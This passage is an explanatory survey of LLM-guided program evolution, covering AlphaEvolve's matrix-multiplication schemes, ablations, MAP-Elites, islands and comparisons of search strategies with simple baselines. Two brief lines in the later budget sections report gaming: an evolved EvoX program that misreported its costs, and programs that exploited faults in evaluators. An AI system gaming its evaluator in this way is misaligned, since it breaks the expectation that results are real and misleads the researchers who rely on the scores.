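Rounding may explain one of the two failures. AlphaEvolve's scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×9 matrix uses 108 multiplications, while the best known scheme uses 104. In the title of a paper on the 104-multiplication scheme, A. Smirnov asks whether it is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, a search whose evaluator accepts only whole and half numbers could not have found it. The other failure, on 6×6 matrices (156 multiplications against 153), may be due to memory, which the evolved programs often ran out of on sizes beyond 5×5.

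### What others have shown about the result

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the scheme as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting". The words "in this setting" matter because methods with fewer multiplications already existed. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* presents one with 46. Such methods rely on $ab = ba$, which holds for ordinary numbers but not for matrix blocks. The comparison with Strassen is fair because these methods can't be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

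AlphaEvolve was probably the second to find a 48-multiplication scheme for complex matrices. Novikov and colleagues say it was the first method to do so, but Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, add that the earlier scheme can't be rewritten without complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's can, so the two schemes are really different.

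The rewriting made the result much more useful. Multiplying two complex numbers generally takes at least three real multiplications, so AlphaEvolve's original scheme was of little use for real matrices. Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers with a change of coordinates based on the identity

$$(U^{-1}AV)(V^{-1}BW) = U^{-1}(AB)W,$$

which holds for any invertible matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$. Applying a scheme to the transformed matrices and then undoing the transformation gives another scheme with the same number of multiplications but different weights. The difficulty is finding a transformation that makes all 48 terms rational at once. Here the scheme's symmetries helped, because they generate 16 of the terms from a single term and the other 32 from another. The mathematicians only had to find a transformation that made these two terms and four basic symmetries rational. The resulting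 scheme works in any number system in which it is possible to divide by two.

A noisy numerical search found the scheme without being set up to look for symmetry, but the catalogue at the University of Lille lists 64 symmetries for it. This is a little surprising, because Novikov and colleagues hypothesized that evolved search programs are better suited to solutions without much symmetry.

The practical gain is small. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the scheme to 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, such as additions. Two rounds of Winograd's variant of Strassen's method take 49 multiplications and 165 additions of blocks, so the new scheme uses one fewer block multiplication but 39 more of the other operations. If the ordinary method multiplies the blocks, the new scheme is worthwhile once they have more than 20 rows,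 but it saves at most about 2% per round. Moving data also takes time. The MaplePrimes article reports that the mathematics software Maple generally uses the ordinary method.

Fast schemes can also magnify rounding errors. When the number of rows increases fourfold, the error bound for the 2026 version by Dumas and colleagues grows by a factor of about 25, compared with 38 for their first rational version.

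Epoch AI lists a scheme for 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem and thinks 48 is unlikely to be the minimum. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, found one that works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A separate theoretical question is how the number of multiplications grows for very large matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preprint in November 2026 arguing that the exponent of this growth is 9/4, along with a partial machine-checked proof. If the proof holds, it implies only that a scheme for 4×4 matrices needs at least $4^{9/4}$ multiplications, so 23 or more.

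This kind of discovery does not require language models. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, 2025) improved the best known rank for about thirty matrix sizes with a specialised search that moves between correct schemes through small rewrites. AlphaEvolve's advantage is that the same system also works on circle packing and data centres. A purpose-built search remains a strong competitor on problems that specialists have studied for decades.

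### Which parts of the loop matter

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's components by removing them one at a time. They used two tasks: the matrix problem, and the *kissing number* problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. (In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number from 592 to 593.)

| Component removed | What the search did instead | Tasks |
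|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
| Context in the prompt | Left out the added information about the problem | Both |
| Meta prompts | Did without instructions written by the model | Matrices |
| Whole-file editing | Let the model change only the part that measures the error | Matrices |
| Mixture of models | Used a single small model | Matrices |

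The full system did best on both tasks, and the researchers conclude that every component made a significant difference. They plotted the results as curves from three runs per setting but gave no figures for how much performance fell without each component, so the size of each contribution is hard to judge. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who has written critical notes on AlphaEvolve, also complains that valuable information about the system has not been published.

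The most informative comparison is the one without evolution, in which the model is repeatedly asked to improve the first program. Building on programs found earlier in the search works better, which agrees with FunSearch's results. The comparison does not show that AlphaEvolve needs an elaborate archive, because a search that only kept editing its best program would also build on earlier ones.

The test of the models is harder to interpret. The full system used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Replacing them with one small model removed both the stronger model and the variety of models, so the loss of either could explain the worse results.

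### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues compared models more directly in 2025, again on the autocorrelation problem. They ran 50 experiments with a cheap model and 20 with an expensive one, which cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. (A token is a short piece of text.) The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, it cost between 1/15 and 2/15 as much overall. The cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run the cheap model many times, which cost a few US dollars in model calls.

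The cheap model's advantage shrinks on harder problems, where it tended to need even more calls relative to the expensive model. On Nikodym sets, which are related to the Kakeya problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

The model's price is also only part of the cost, because every proposal needs an evaluation. Suppose an expensive call costs 20 times as much as a cheap one, but the cheap model needs twice as many calls. It then also needs twice as many evaluations, so it costs more overall once an evaluation costs more than 18 cheap calls. The cheap model is the sensible choice for the autocorrelation problem, where evaluation is fast, but it would almost certainly cost more overall if each candidate took 100 hours of computing.

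Georgiev and colleagues found that searches using only expensive models sometimes did worse than searches that occasionally used cheaper ones too. Their explanation is that a weaker model produces worse ideas on average but may try a very different approach. This is plausible because a language model's edits often lead back to programs it has already written, but they did not quantify the effect or test the explanation. A search with two equally strong models from different developers would help separate the benefit of variety from that of lower cost.

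## Keeping the search from settling on one kind of solution

Searches narrow for two main reasons: selection favours relatives of the leading program, and language models keep returning to familiar ideas.

Selection can narrow a search quickly. Suppose an archive keeps the 40 best programs and the search adds ten candidates a round. If the best program scores 2.60, slightly edited versions of it score 2.59, and no other program scores above 2.58, the best program and its variants can fill the archive in four rounds. After that, every prompt contains near-copies of one program. Language models tend to continue the pattern in their prompt, so they will probably write another near-copy.

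A bigger archive delays this. In an archive of 10,000 programs, the same takeover would need about 1,000 rounds. *ThetaEvolve* used an archive of that size, compared with 70 programs in OpenEvolve, and found that larger archives gave better final results as compute increased.

The variety of a model's edits depends heavily on the prompt. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiments without selection, when the prompt asked for "a small mutation", the model wrote an average of 52 different programs in 300 edits, but only 1.7 different structures. When the prompt asked for "exploratory modifications", the same model wrote 269 programs with 140 structures, about as many as random edits produced. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept a single structure for all 300 edits, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225. These programs were in a tiny language for steering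 a robot around a grid, so the numbers may not carry over to Python. But prompts with similar meanings often gave very different results, so it's worth testing a few without selection before an expensive search.

### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites prevents a takeover by making each program compete only with programs of the same kind. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, ask the user to choose a few *descriptors*, which are measurable features other than the score. For a robot, these might be height and weight. Dividing each descriptor into ranges gives a grid of *cells*, and each cell holds one candidate. After some random candidates have started the grid off, the algorithm repeats these steps:

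```
parent = random choice from the filled cells
child  = edit(parent)
cell   = cell matching the child's descriptors
if cell is empty or child scores higher than its occupant:
    put child in cell
```

In a simple packing problem, a bag can hold 10 kg. Item A weighs 6 kg and is worth £10, while items B and C weigh 5 kg and are worth £7 each. Each edit adds or removes one item. A greedy search that starts from the empty bag and always takes the best edit adds A first. It is then stuck at £10, because adding B or C would make the bag too heavy and removing A would reduce the value to zero. The best bag holds B and C and is worth £14.

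Now give the archive two cells, one for bags with A and one for bags without it, and start from the bag where the greedy search got stuck:

| Edit | Best bag with A | Best bag without A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, £10 | None |
| Remove A | A, £10 | Empty bag, £0 |
| Add B to the empty bag | A, £10 | B, £7 |
| Add C to the bag with B | A, £10 | B and C, £14 |

The archive stores the empty bag, which is worthless, only because its cell is unoccupied, and storing it lets the search reach the best bag. With random choices, the search may take longer than it does in the four rows, but no step can make the best bag unreachable.

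The choice of descriptor matters more than the number of cells. If the cells were for bags with no items, one item and two items, the search would still get stuck. The bag with only B, worth £7, would be in the same cell as the bag with only A, worth £10, so the search would discard it.

Systems that evolve programs often use descriptors about as crude as the number of items. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for retrieving documents, uses the length of the code and its edit distance from other programs, which is roughly the number of characters that must change to turn one text into the other. These descriptors work for any problem and take almost no compute, but they may not separate the ideas that matter. For the circle problem, I would rather separate programs by whether their packings are symmetric, or by how many circles touch the walls.

 

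Maintaining variety also leaves fewer proposals that build on the best program. If the search chooses evenly among 100 filled cells, the best program is the parent in only one of every 100 proposals on average. Many systems therefore favour strong programs some of the time. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) uses MAP-Elites only to choose the inspirations. It picks the best program on the current island as the parent with probability 0.7 and explores otherwise.

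### Islands

Islands keep families of solutions apart without any descriptors. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) says AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve use them to counter *premature convergence*, where the search settles on one kind of solution while better kinds remain unexplored.

In FunSearch, every island starts with a copy of the same program. For each prompt, the system picks an island at random, takes two programs from it, and stores the new program on the same island. Every four hours it ranks the islands by their best programs and wipes the worse half. Each wiped island restarts with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Promising islands run for longer, but each reset removes variety. With ten islands, all programs after the first reset descend from those on at most five of the original islands.

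Other systems move programs between islands instead. *RankEvolve* regularly copies the top programs on each island to neighbouring islands, and never moves the same program twice. *ShinkaEvolve* allows occasional migration but doesn't let each island's best program migrate, so that one program can't take over every island. Frequent migration of the best programs spreads good ideas faster but makes the islands behave more like a single population.

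Within an island, Romera-Paredes and colleagues group programs by their scores on each test input. Two programs that score (10, 30) and (20, 20) have the same average but belong to different groups. The system chooses a group first and then a program within it, so 50 copies of one idea count as one group. It chooses group $i$, with average score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}.$$

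The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. If two groups' scores differ by 1, the better group is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at $T = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $T = 0.1$. FunSearch lowers $T$ as an island fills up, then periodically raises it. With only one test input, the grouping can't separate different solutions that have the same score. The star and the path on five points both score 4, so they would share a group.

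### Rejecting near-copies and choosing among models

*ShinkaEvolve* counts how often the search has already used each parent. It chooses program $i$ with probability proportional to

$$w_i = \sigma\big(\lambda(F_i - F_{\text{median}})\big) \times \frac{1}{1 + N_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the program's score, $N_i$ is its number of children, and $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 for a program with the median score. A leader with nine children therefore has a weight of at most 0.1, while a median program with none has a weight of 0.5.

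The system also filters new programs before it runs them. An embedding model turns the code into a list of numbers, which the system compares with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different, and the system discards it if it isn't. This saves evaluations, but not the model call that wrote the program.

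Finally, *ShinkaEvolve* learns which language models to use. It applies UCB1, a standard rule that favours options with good results so far but gives a bonus to rarely tried ones. A model earns credit only when its program beats both the parent and the starting program. The credit is $e^{g} - 1$ for a gain of $g$, which is meant to favour bold improvements. But for gains as small as 0.001, credit is almost proportional to the gain, so bold improvements get almost no extra credit late in a problem like circle packing.

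On that problem, always editing the best program worked well at first but soon levelled off, while results kept improving with the weighted choice of parents. Rejecting near-copies also helped a lot, but the language-model judge added little. The paper's text describes the benefit of learning which models to use as significant, but a figure caption describes it as slight. Findings on MAP-Elites also conflict. *CodeEvolve* (2025) found it necessary for beating AlphaEvolve's results, whereas *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from adding MAP-Elites, inspirations and islands to a greedy search.

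These methods can't guarantee new ideas. When *ShinkaEvolve* started from another AI system's strong solutions to ten programming contests, it raised the scores by about 2.3% on average, but its programs stayed close to the originals.

### Whether novelty predicts success

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that produce more novel candidates get better results. They compared 15 models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, on two versions of each of four tasks: finding short tours of cities, improving prompts, finding equations for oscillating systems, and writing rules for packing items into bins. All the models used the same simple search, which took parents from the top-scoring 20% of the archive. They ran each model twice on each task, for 30 rounds per run, and collected about 72,000 candidates in total.

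The researchers defined a candidate's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier candidate. For tours, the distance was the share of legs that differed. For equations and packing rules, they compared the candidates' outputs on a fixed set of inputs, so rewording the code did not increase novelty.

Average novelty had almost no relationship with the final score. The best predictor was how often a run beat its own previous best, which explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without a search. This is partly circular, because a run that keeps raising its best score tends to finish high. Models that made larger changes did worse, but this relationship disappeared after accounting for how often children beat their parents. Large changes therefore seem to hurt mainly because they are less likely to be improvements.

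Novelty helped when the candidates in a round were close together. In successful runs, the search gradually concentrated on one region and kept finding small improvements there, while searches with weaker models moved around without settling. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model had the highest average final score, 81.6 out of 100, although GPT-4o was clearly better when neither model used search.

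In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues had a second model write some of the candidates. It was about as good as the first model at the task without a search, but its candidates improved on their parents less often. The more candidates it wrote, the worse the results were for 60-city tours and bin packing, though the effect was weaker for prompts. This is evidence that steady refinement matters, but the two models may have differed in other ways.

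In one study, rounds in which good candidates were spread over several regions were less likely to produce a new best, which is evidence against keeping many alternatives. But each run had only about 300 proposals, so dividing them among several regions left few for each. The study also didn't use islands or MAP-Elites, so the novelty it measured came from models whose proposals drifted, not from an archive that protected alternatives. A sensible compromise is to store several kinds of solution and refine each in small steps.

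A high-scoring program is not always a good parent. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each program with the concepts it uses, arranged in a tree from general to specific. Their system compares how common each concept is in high-scoring and low-scoring programs. If a concept appears in 60% of the high-scoring programs and 20% of the low-scoring ones, using it triples a program's weight when the system selects parents.

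Over 60 runs of 25 steps on each of several mathematical problems, this method beat choosing the best program, choosing among the top five, and choosing at random. Most of the gain came from having fewer poor runs. Successful and unsuccessful runs identified similar useful concepts, but the successful ones learned more about which concepts to avoid. Because each run had only 25 steps, the experiment provides little evidence about searches that stall after thousands of proposals.

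### Recognising premature convergence

It is more worrying when the programs become more alike and the best score stops rising than when either happens alone. A flat best score is the easiest sign to notice, but it also occurs when a search has found the best possible solution. Shrinking distances between programs can also occur in a successful search, as Zhang and colleagues' successful runs became more concentrated too.

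Family trees can also show a loss of diversity. If every program in the archive at step 500 descends from a single program at step 400, all the other lines have died out, and the search can no longer build on them, even if it is still improving.

The log may also contain old ideas under new names. A model might call one proposal "adaptive annealing" and a later one "dynamic cooling" when both do the same thing. Replacing names and constants with placeholders and comparing what remains will reveal many of these repeats. It can also reveal loops. One of Gurkan and colleagues' chains alternated between two programs for most of its 300 steps.

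Text is an unreliable guide to behaviour, however. In Python, `min(x)` and `sorted(x)[0]` look different but both return the smallest number in a list. *ThetaEvolve* penalises programs that match a stored one once comments are removed, but this check would miss such a pair. Programs that look almost identical can also behave very differently. One of Zhang and colleagues' starting rules for bin packing gives each bin the priority `-(bins - item)`, which puts the item where it leaves the least space. Deleting the minus sign reverses the rule, putting the item where it leaves the most space, but a filter based on similar text could easily discard this change. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note more generally that widely varied behaviours need not come from widely varied descriptions. Running both programs on the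 same inputs is the most reliable way to compare them.

To find out whether a search has converged too early, a researcher can start new runs from different programs, preferably with different models. If a new run finds a better solution, the first search converged too early. In the circle problem, for example, AlphaEvolve found a symmetric packing, but *ShinkaEvolve* and *ThetaEvolve* later found asymmetric ones that score about 0.00012 higher. The two later packings look alike even though different models produced them, which suggests that those searches converged on a good solution. The similarity doesn't prove that the solution is good, because models trained on similar code may overlook the same ideas.

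## Choosing a search strategy and dividing the budget

Archives, islands and filters all use part of the budget, so a strategy that includes them should at least beat two simpler ones. *Independent sampling* asks the model to solve the task from scratch many times and keeps the best program. *Greedy editing* always gives the model the best program so far and asks for better versions. To show that its archive is useful, a strategy must beat greedy editing, which keeps only the best program.

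Independent sampling has become harder to beat. FunSearch beat it, but with a weaker model that wrote one short function at a time. Newer models can write a complete optimiser in a single reply, which leaves less for the search to improve.

### Thirty strategies and no clear winner

Gupta and colleagues started from greedy editing and added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time: a larger pool of parents, occasional random parents, more steps with fewer versions per step, MAP-Elites with inspirations, and islands. In a second series of experiments, they added tree search, which credits each program with the best score among its descendants and gives a bonus to programs that have rarely been parents.

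This produced 30 strategies. The researchers tested them with four open models, of 3, 4, 20 and 120 billion parameters, on three mathematical problems. These were the 26 circles, a problem about autocorrelation, and the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Testing all 12 pairs of model and problem took over 3.1 million model outputs. Within each pair, every strategy had the same number of proposals per run, from 160 for the largest model to 1,600 for the two smallest.

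The researchers ran each strategy five times per pair and took the best run as its result. To judge whether that result could be luck, they ran greedy editing on each pair 100 times with a small model and 30 times with a larger one. They then drew five of these runs at random, noted the best, and repeated this 100,000 times. If the best greedy run did as well as the new strategy in only 2% of the draws, for example, the strategy's result would be unusually good.

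To compare the strategies, they estimated how often each one would beat a random set of greedy runs on at least seven of the 12 pairs. The top strategy had a 91.4% chance of doing so. It was the same as greedy editing except that, 20% of the time, it picked a parent at random from all earlier programs. On its own, this result has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a strategy no better than greedy editing would do at least this well 2.3% of the time. But with 30 strategies, there is about an even chance that at least one would look this good by luck, assuming the tests are independent. After a standard correction for this, the p-value was 0.678, so there is no good evidence that the top strategy is better than greedy editing.

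The full OpenEvolve configuration came last, with a 3.3% chance. Its results also varied a great deal from model to model, as the average scores on the Heilbronn problem show:

| Strategy | 4-billion-parameter model | 20-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy editing | 0.321 | 0.830 |
| OpenEvolve, one island | 0.589 | 0.652 |
| OpenEvolve, several islands | 0.116 | 0.892 |

A single island was the best choice for one model and the worst for the other, so a researcher who generalized from either model would have been wrong about the other. However, each OpenEvolve figure averages only five runs.

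The study covers only three mathematical problems and open models of at most 120 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best current models. The budgets were also so small that separate populations had very little time to develop, since four islands sharing 160 proposals get 40 each. The results suffice to show that OpenEvolve's extra parts are a poor default for searches of this size, but not that all 30 strategies are equally good, because five runs can easily miss a moderate improvement.

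### Starting many runs and dropping the weak ones

If nobody knows the best strategy in advance, it makes sense to start several and see which does well. This only works if early scores predict final ones. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between early and final scores was at most 0.47 after a tenth of a run, but it exceeded 0.70 by halfway in 11 of the 12 pairs.

Their best schedule starts 12 runs with different strategies. It keeps the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two at halfway and the best one after three-quarters. The total cost is $(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) \times \tfrac14 = 5$ full runs. The researchers simulated this schedule using their stored runs and compared it with other ways to spend the same budget:

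| Use of five full runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen strategy, five times | 82.49% |
| Greedy editing, five times | 84.35% |
| Five different strategies, once each | 84.54% |
| Twelve strategies, dropping the weakest | 85.75% |

Every schedule tested beat greedy editing on average, so the gain doesn't depend on picking the best schedule afterwards. But nearly two-thirds of the 1.4-point gain over greedy editing comes from a single pairing of model and problem, the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, where the score rose from 24.5% to 35.1%. On the same problem, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 56.1% to 52.4%. Dropping weak runs is still a reasonable default, as long as the first cut comes late enough to keep strategies that start slowly.

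### Simple baselines in four domains

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared established systems with independent sampling and with a slightly more complex baseline, *sequential conditioned sampling*. On the mathematical problems, this baseline uses the language model to generate 20 programs, then 20 more with three from the first batch in the prompt, and so on for ten batches before starting again. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran successfully, regardless of score.

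| Domain | Budget for each task | Established system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Conditioned sampling matched or beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristics for hard optimisation problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each mathematical problem, so luck could have changed several of these results. Poor set-up is a less likely explanation, because ShinkaEvolve's first author helped with the runs and the researchers tuned some of its settings. In the competitions, both baselines needed an extra step to fix errors, because first drafts almost never ran.

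The fourth domain was designing *scaffolds*, sequences of model calls that together answer a question. The questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each search chose the scaffold that did best on the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each. On the 2025 questions, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, and all of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When the researchers tested the scaffolds again with ten attempts per question, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

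Choosing the highest of many noisy scores explains much of the fall. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 attempts per question to reduce the standard deviation of the accuracy to half a point, which implies about 2.2 points with three attempts. If 50 scaffolds were equally good, the highest-scoring one would then look about five points better than it was. The 2025 questions were probably harder too, since the accuracy of the majority vote fell by about five points. Together, these effects account for a fall of about ten points. Retesting the top 20% of scaffolds with more attempts reduces the effect of luck and takes only modest extra compute. With retesting and a more robust way of comparing scores, independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

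The prompt and the problem statement can matter more than the strategy. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem includes expert hints. It reached its published result in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines worse, and the sum of radii from conditioned sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Comparing systems that each use their own prompt therefore gives little evidence about the search strategies.

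Gideoni and colleagues also changed the statement of the uncertainty inequality problem, in which a smaller bound is better. The usual version builds a function from four terms, and AlphaEvolve and all three of their methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. A person made this change, and no search strategy could have made it because the old evaluator accepted only four terms.

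### The best of several runs

Researchers usually run a search several times and keep the best result, so average scores can be misleading. Suppose they have $n$ finished runs with scores sorted upwards, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$. If they drew $k$ of these runs at random, the expected best score would be

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} s_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to draw $k$ of the $n$ runs. Run $i$ is the best run drawn when the other $k-1$ all come from the $i-1$ runs ranked below it.

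If four runs score 1, 2, 3 and 10, the formula for $k = 1$ gives their average, 4. For $k = 2$ there are six pairs. The best score is 2 in one pair, 3 in two and 10 in three, so the expected best is $(2 + 3 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 10)/6$, or about 6.33. A strategy that always scores 5 is therefore better with a budget of one run and worse with a budget of two.

If the goal is to reach a fixed target, such as a record, the chance of success is more useful. If $c$ of $n$ runs reached the target, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs chosen at random from the $n$ reached it is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Four of FunSearch's 140 cap set runs succeeded, so the chance with 35 runs is 69%.

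Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, used the expected best score to compare OpenEvolve with two newer strategies: EvoX, which also evolves its rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it goes. They ran each strategy 40 times on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run and GPT-5 mini as the model. The order of the strategies changed between one run and 40 on several tasks, including Cloudcast, which is about sending data cheaply between clouds, and the Heilbronn problem:

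| Strategy | Cloudcast, 1 run | Cloudcast, 40 runs | Heilbronn, 1 run | Heilbronn, 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 | 3.04 | 3.50 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 | 2.93 | 3.39 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 | 2.96 | 3.52 |

(Cloudcast scores are in thousandths and Heilbronn scores in hundredths.)

On Cloudcast, EvoX went from last to first. But the scores for 40 runs are less reliable than they look. The formula gives the top run a weight of $k/n$, so when $k$ and $n$ are both 40, the expected best is the highest observed score. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast depends on one run, and the same team later found that the top EvoX program there misreported its costs. The Heilbronn reversal doesn't have that problem, but EvoX's lead is less than 1%. On a third task, job scheduling, a faulty evaluator distorted the ranking.

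Oved and colleagues also tested how best to divide a fixed number of proposals between width and depth. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, a task about placing models on GPUs, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. The difference hardly matters on this task, because going from one full run to 40 raised the score by less than 0.1% for both strategies. On Cloudcast, where extra runs helped much more, all three strategies did best with five to seven runs of 114 to 162 proposals. Several fairly deep runs therefore seem a sensible starting point, though the best split may well differ on other tasks.

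### Proposals, tokens, money and time

Comparing strategies at equal numbers of proposals is fair only if proposals use about the same number of tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in 600 runs of the same three strategies in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. A proposal took about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, 27,000 with EvoX and 34,000 with AdaEvolve. An independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000, because its prompt contains the task description but no earlier programs. With equal numbers of proposals, evolution used nearly six times as many tokens as independent sampling.

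When the researchers gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited faults in the evaluators, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 task-strategy pairs and trailed slightly in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. Counting model calls instead of proposals made almost no difference, since later calls also have longer prompts.

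Whether the budget is counted in proposals or tokens matters less here than the title suggests. Evolution's average lead was about 9% with equal proposals and 7% with equal tokens. Even a lead of 5% or less can be important. In the circle problem, evolution led by up to 4%, which is also the difference between the best known packing and a plain five-by-five grid with a small circle added in one gap. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving.

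The results also depend on the model, which makes it hard to say in general how much evolution adds. On Cloudcast, evolution's lead was 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but at most 5% with GPT-5 mini.

Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, so two methods that use the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. Suppose written tokens cost five times as much. An evolutionary proposal that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 4,000 then costs as much as reading 40,000, while an independent sample that reads 1,000 and writes 4,000 costs as much as reading 21,000. The proposal uses 4.8 times as many tokens but costs only 1.9 times as much, so comparing the methods at equal cost would favour evolution more than comparing them at equal tokens.

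Strategies that can work in parallel take less time. In Gideoni and colleagues' mathematical experiments, the baselines took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten, although all had the same $20 budget. In AlphaEvolve's thread experiment, twenty threads finished sooner than two but made more model calls. The extra calls also increased the computing bill, because Georgiev and colleagues gave each evaluation a fixed time limit.

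A search budget is best measured in whatever resource is scarce. If evaluating each candidate takes 100 hours of computing, the cost of tokens is trivial and counting proposals is reasonable. If evaluation takes a second, counting tokens or money is better.

### A $28 search for circle packings

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) tests how simple a search system can be when the model is strong. The system is about 400 lines of Python, with no parent archive and no islands. It shows Claude Fable 5.1 the best solver so far, the scores and the last 12 ideas, and asks for a complete replacement. It keeps the new solver if it raises the total score over 12 packing problems. It also keeps the best packing for each problem, whichever solver found it.

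After 15 rounds, including the starting solver, the project had improved ten records by 2.4% to 5.4% on Packomania, a website that collects the best known packings. Packomania accepted the results. The project took about eight hours on a home computer and cost $27.72 in model calls.

However, the starting solver beat all ten records before the loop made its first model call. It scored 59.39 in total, and the 14 later rounds raised this to 59.98. At least three-quarters of the improvement over the old records therefore came from the starting solver.

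The old records were also weak. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, while the record for 102 was only 5.055. Adding a tiny circle in a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten the record for 102. The same method would have beaten the old records for 103, 105 and 106 circles. For 26 and 32 circles, which researchers have studied more, the project only matched or nearly matched the records.

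The project is good evidence that one person can now improve neglected records cheaply. It is weaker evidence on whether a strong model needs an elaborate strategy for a hard problem, because Sander didn't compare the loop with independent sampling or with running the starting solver for longer. In another test, on integer programming, 75% of attempts to generate code failed.

Comparing cost with improvement also helps decide when to stop. The first five rounds of model calls cost $4.96 and added 0.57 to the total score, while the other nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. Stopping when four rounds together added less than 0.01 would have halved the bill with almost no loss in score. However, Sander tested this rule only on the same run, and it would work poorly for a search that needs a long time to find a new idea.

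### How to make a fair comparison

1. Use the same model, prompt, starting program, evaluator and time limit for every strategy. If a strategy needs its own prompt, test the others with that prompt too.
2. Include independent sampling and greedy editing, and spend as much effort on tuning them as on the new strategy. Choose all settings in trial runs, then discard those runs.
3. Set the budget in whatever is scarce. Record proposals, tokens read, tokens written, computing hours and elapsed time as well, so that others can redo the comparison for their own costs.
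4. Decide how many runs a user would realistically make, and do several times that number. With 20 runs, the expected best of five gives the top run a weight of only 25%. At $20 a run, three strategies would cost $1,200 per problem.
5. Test the winning programs again with a stricter evaluator. If scores are noisy, use fresh test cases, and apply the same checks to the baselines.
6. Report the expected best score for different numbers of runs and different depths, with a measure of uncertainty. Correct for the number of strategies tested, and include several problems and at least two models before recommending a strategy in general.

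A researcher who only wants a good solution can skip most of this section. Independent sampling is a first step that takes little compute, and greedy editing can continue from its best program. If that stalls, the next step is to start several different strategies and drop the weak ones halfway.

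## Letting the model direct the search or learn during it

In AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, fixed rules determine which programs the model is shown, and the model's weights never change. Some newer systems give control of the search to a *coding agent*, a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Others train the model on the problem during the search.

### Coding agents in place of fixed rules

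*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) gives an agent the earlier programs, the evaluator and reference manuals, and lets it choose what to read, edit and test. If an edit fails, the agent can read the error message and repair the code before it commits a new version.

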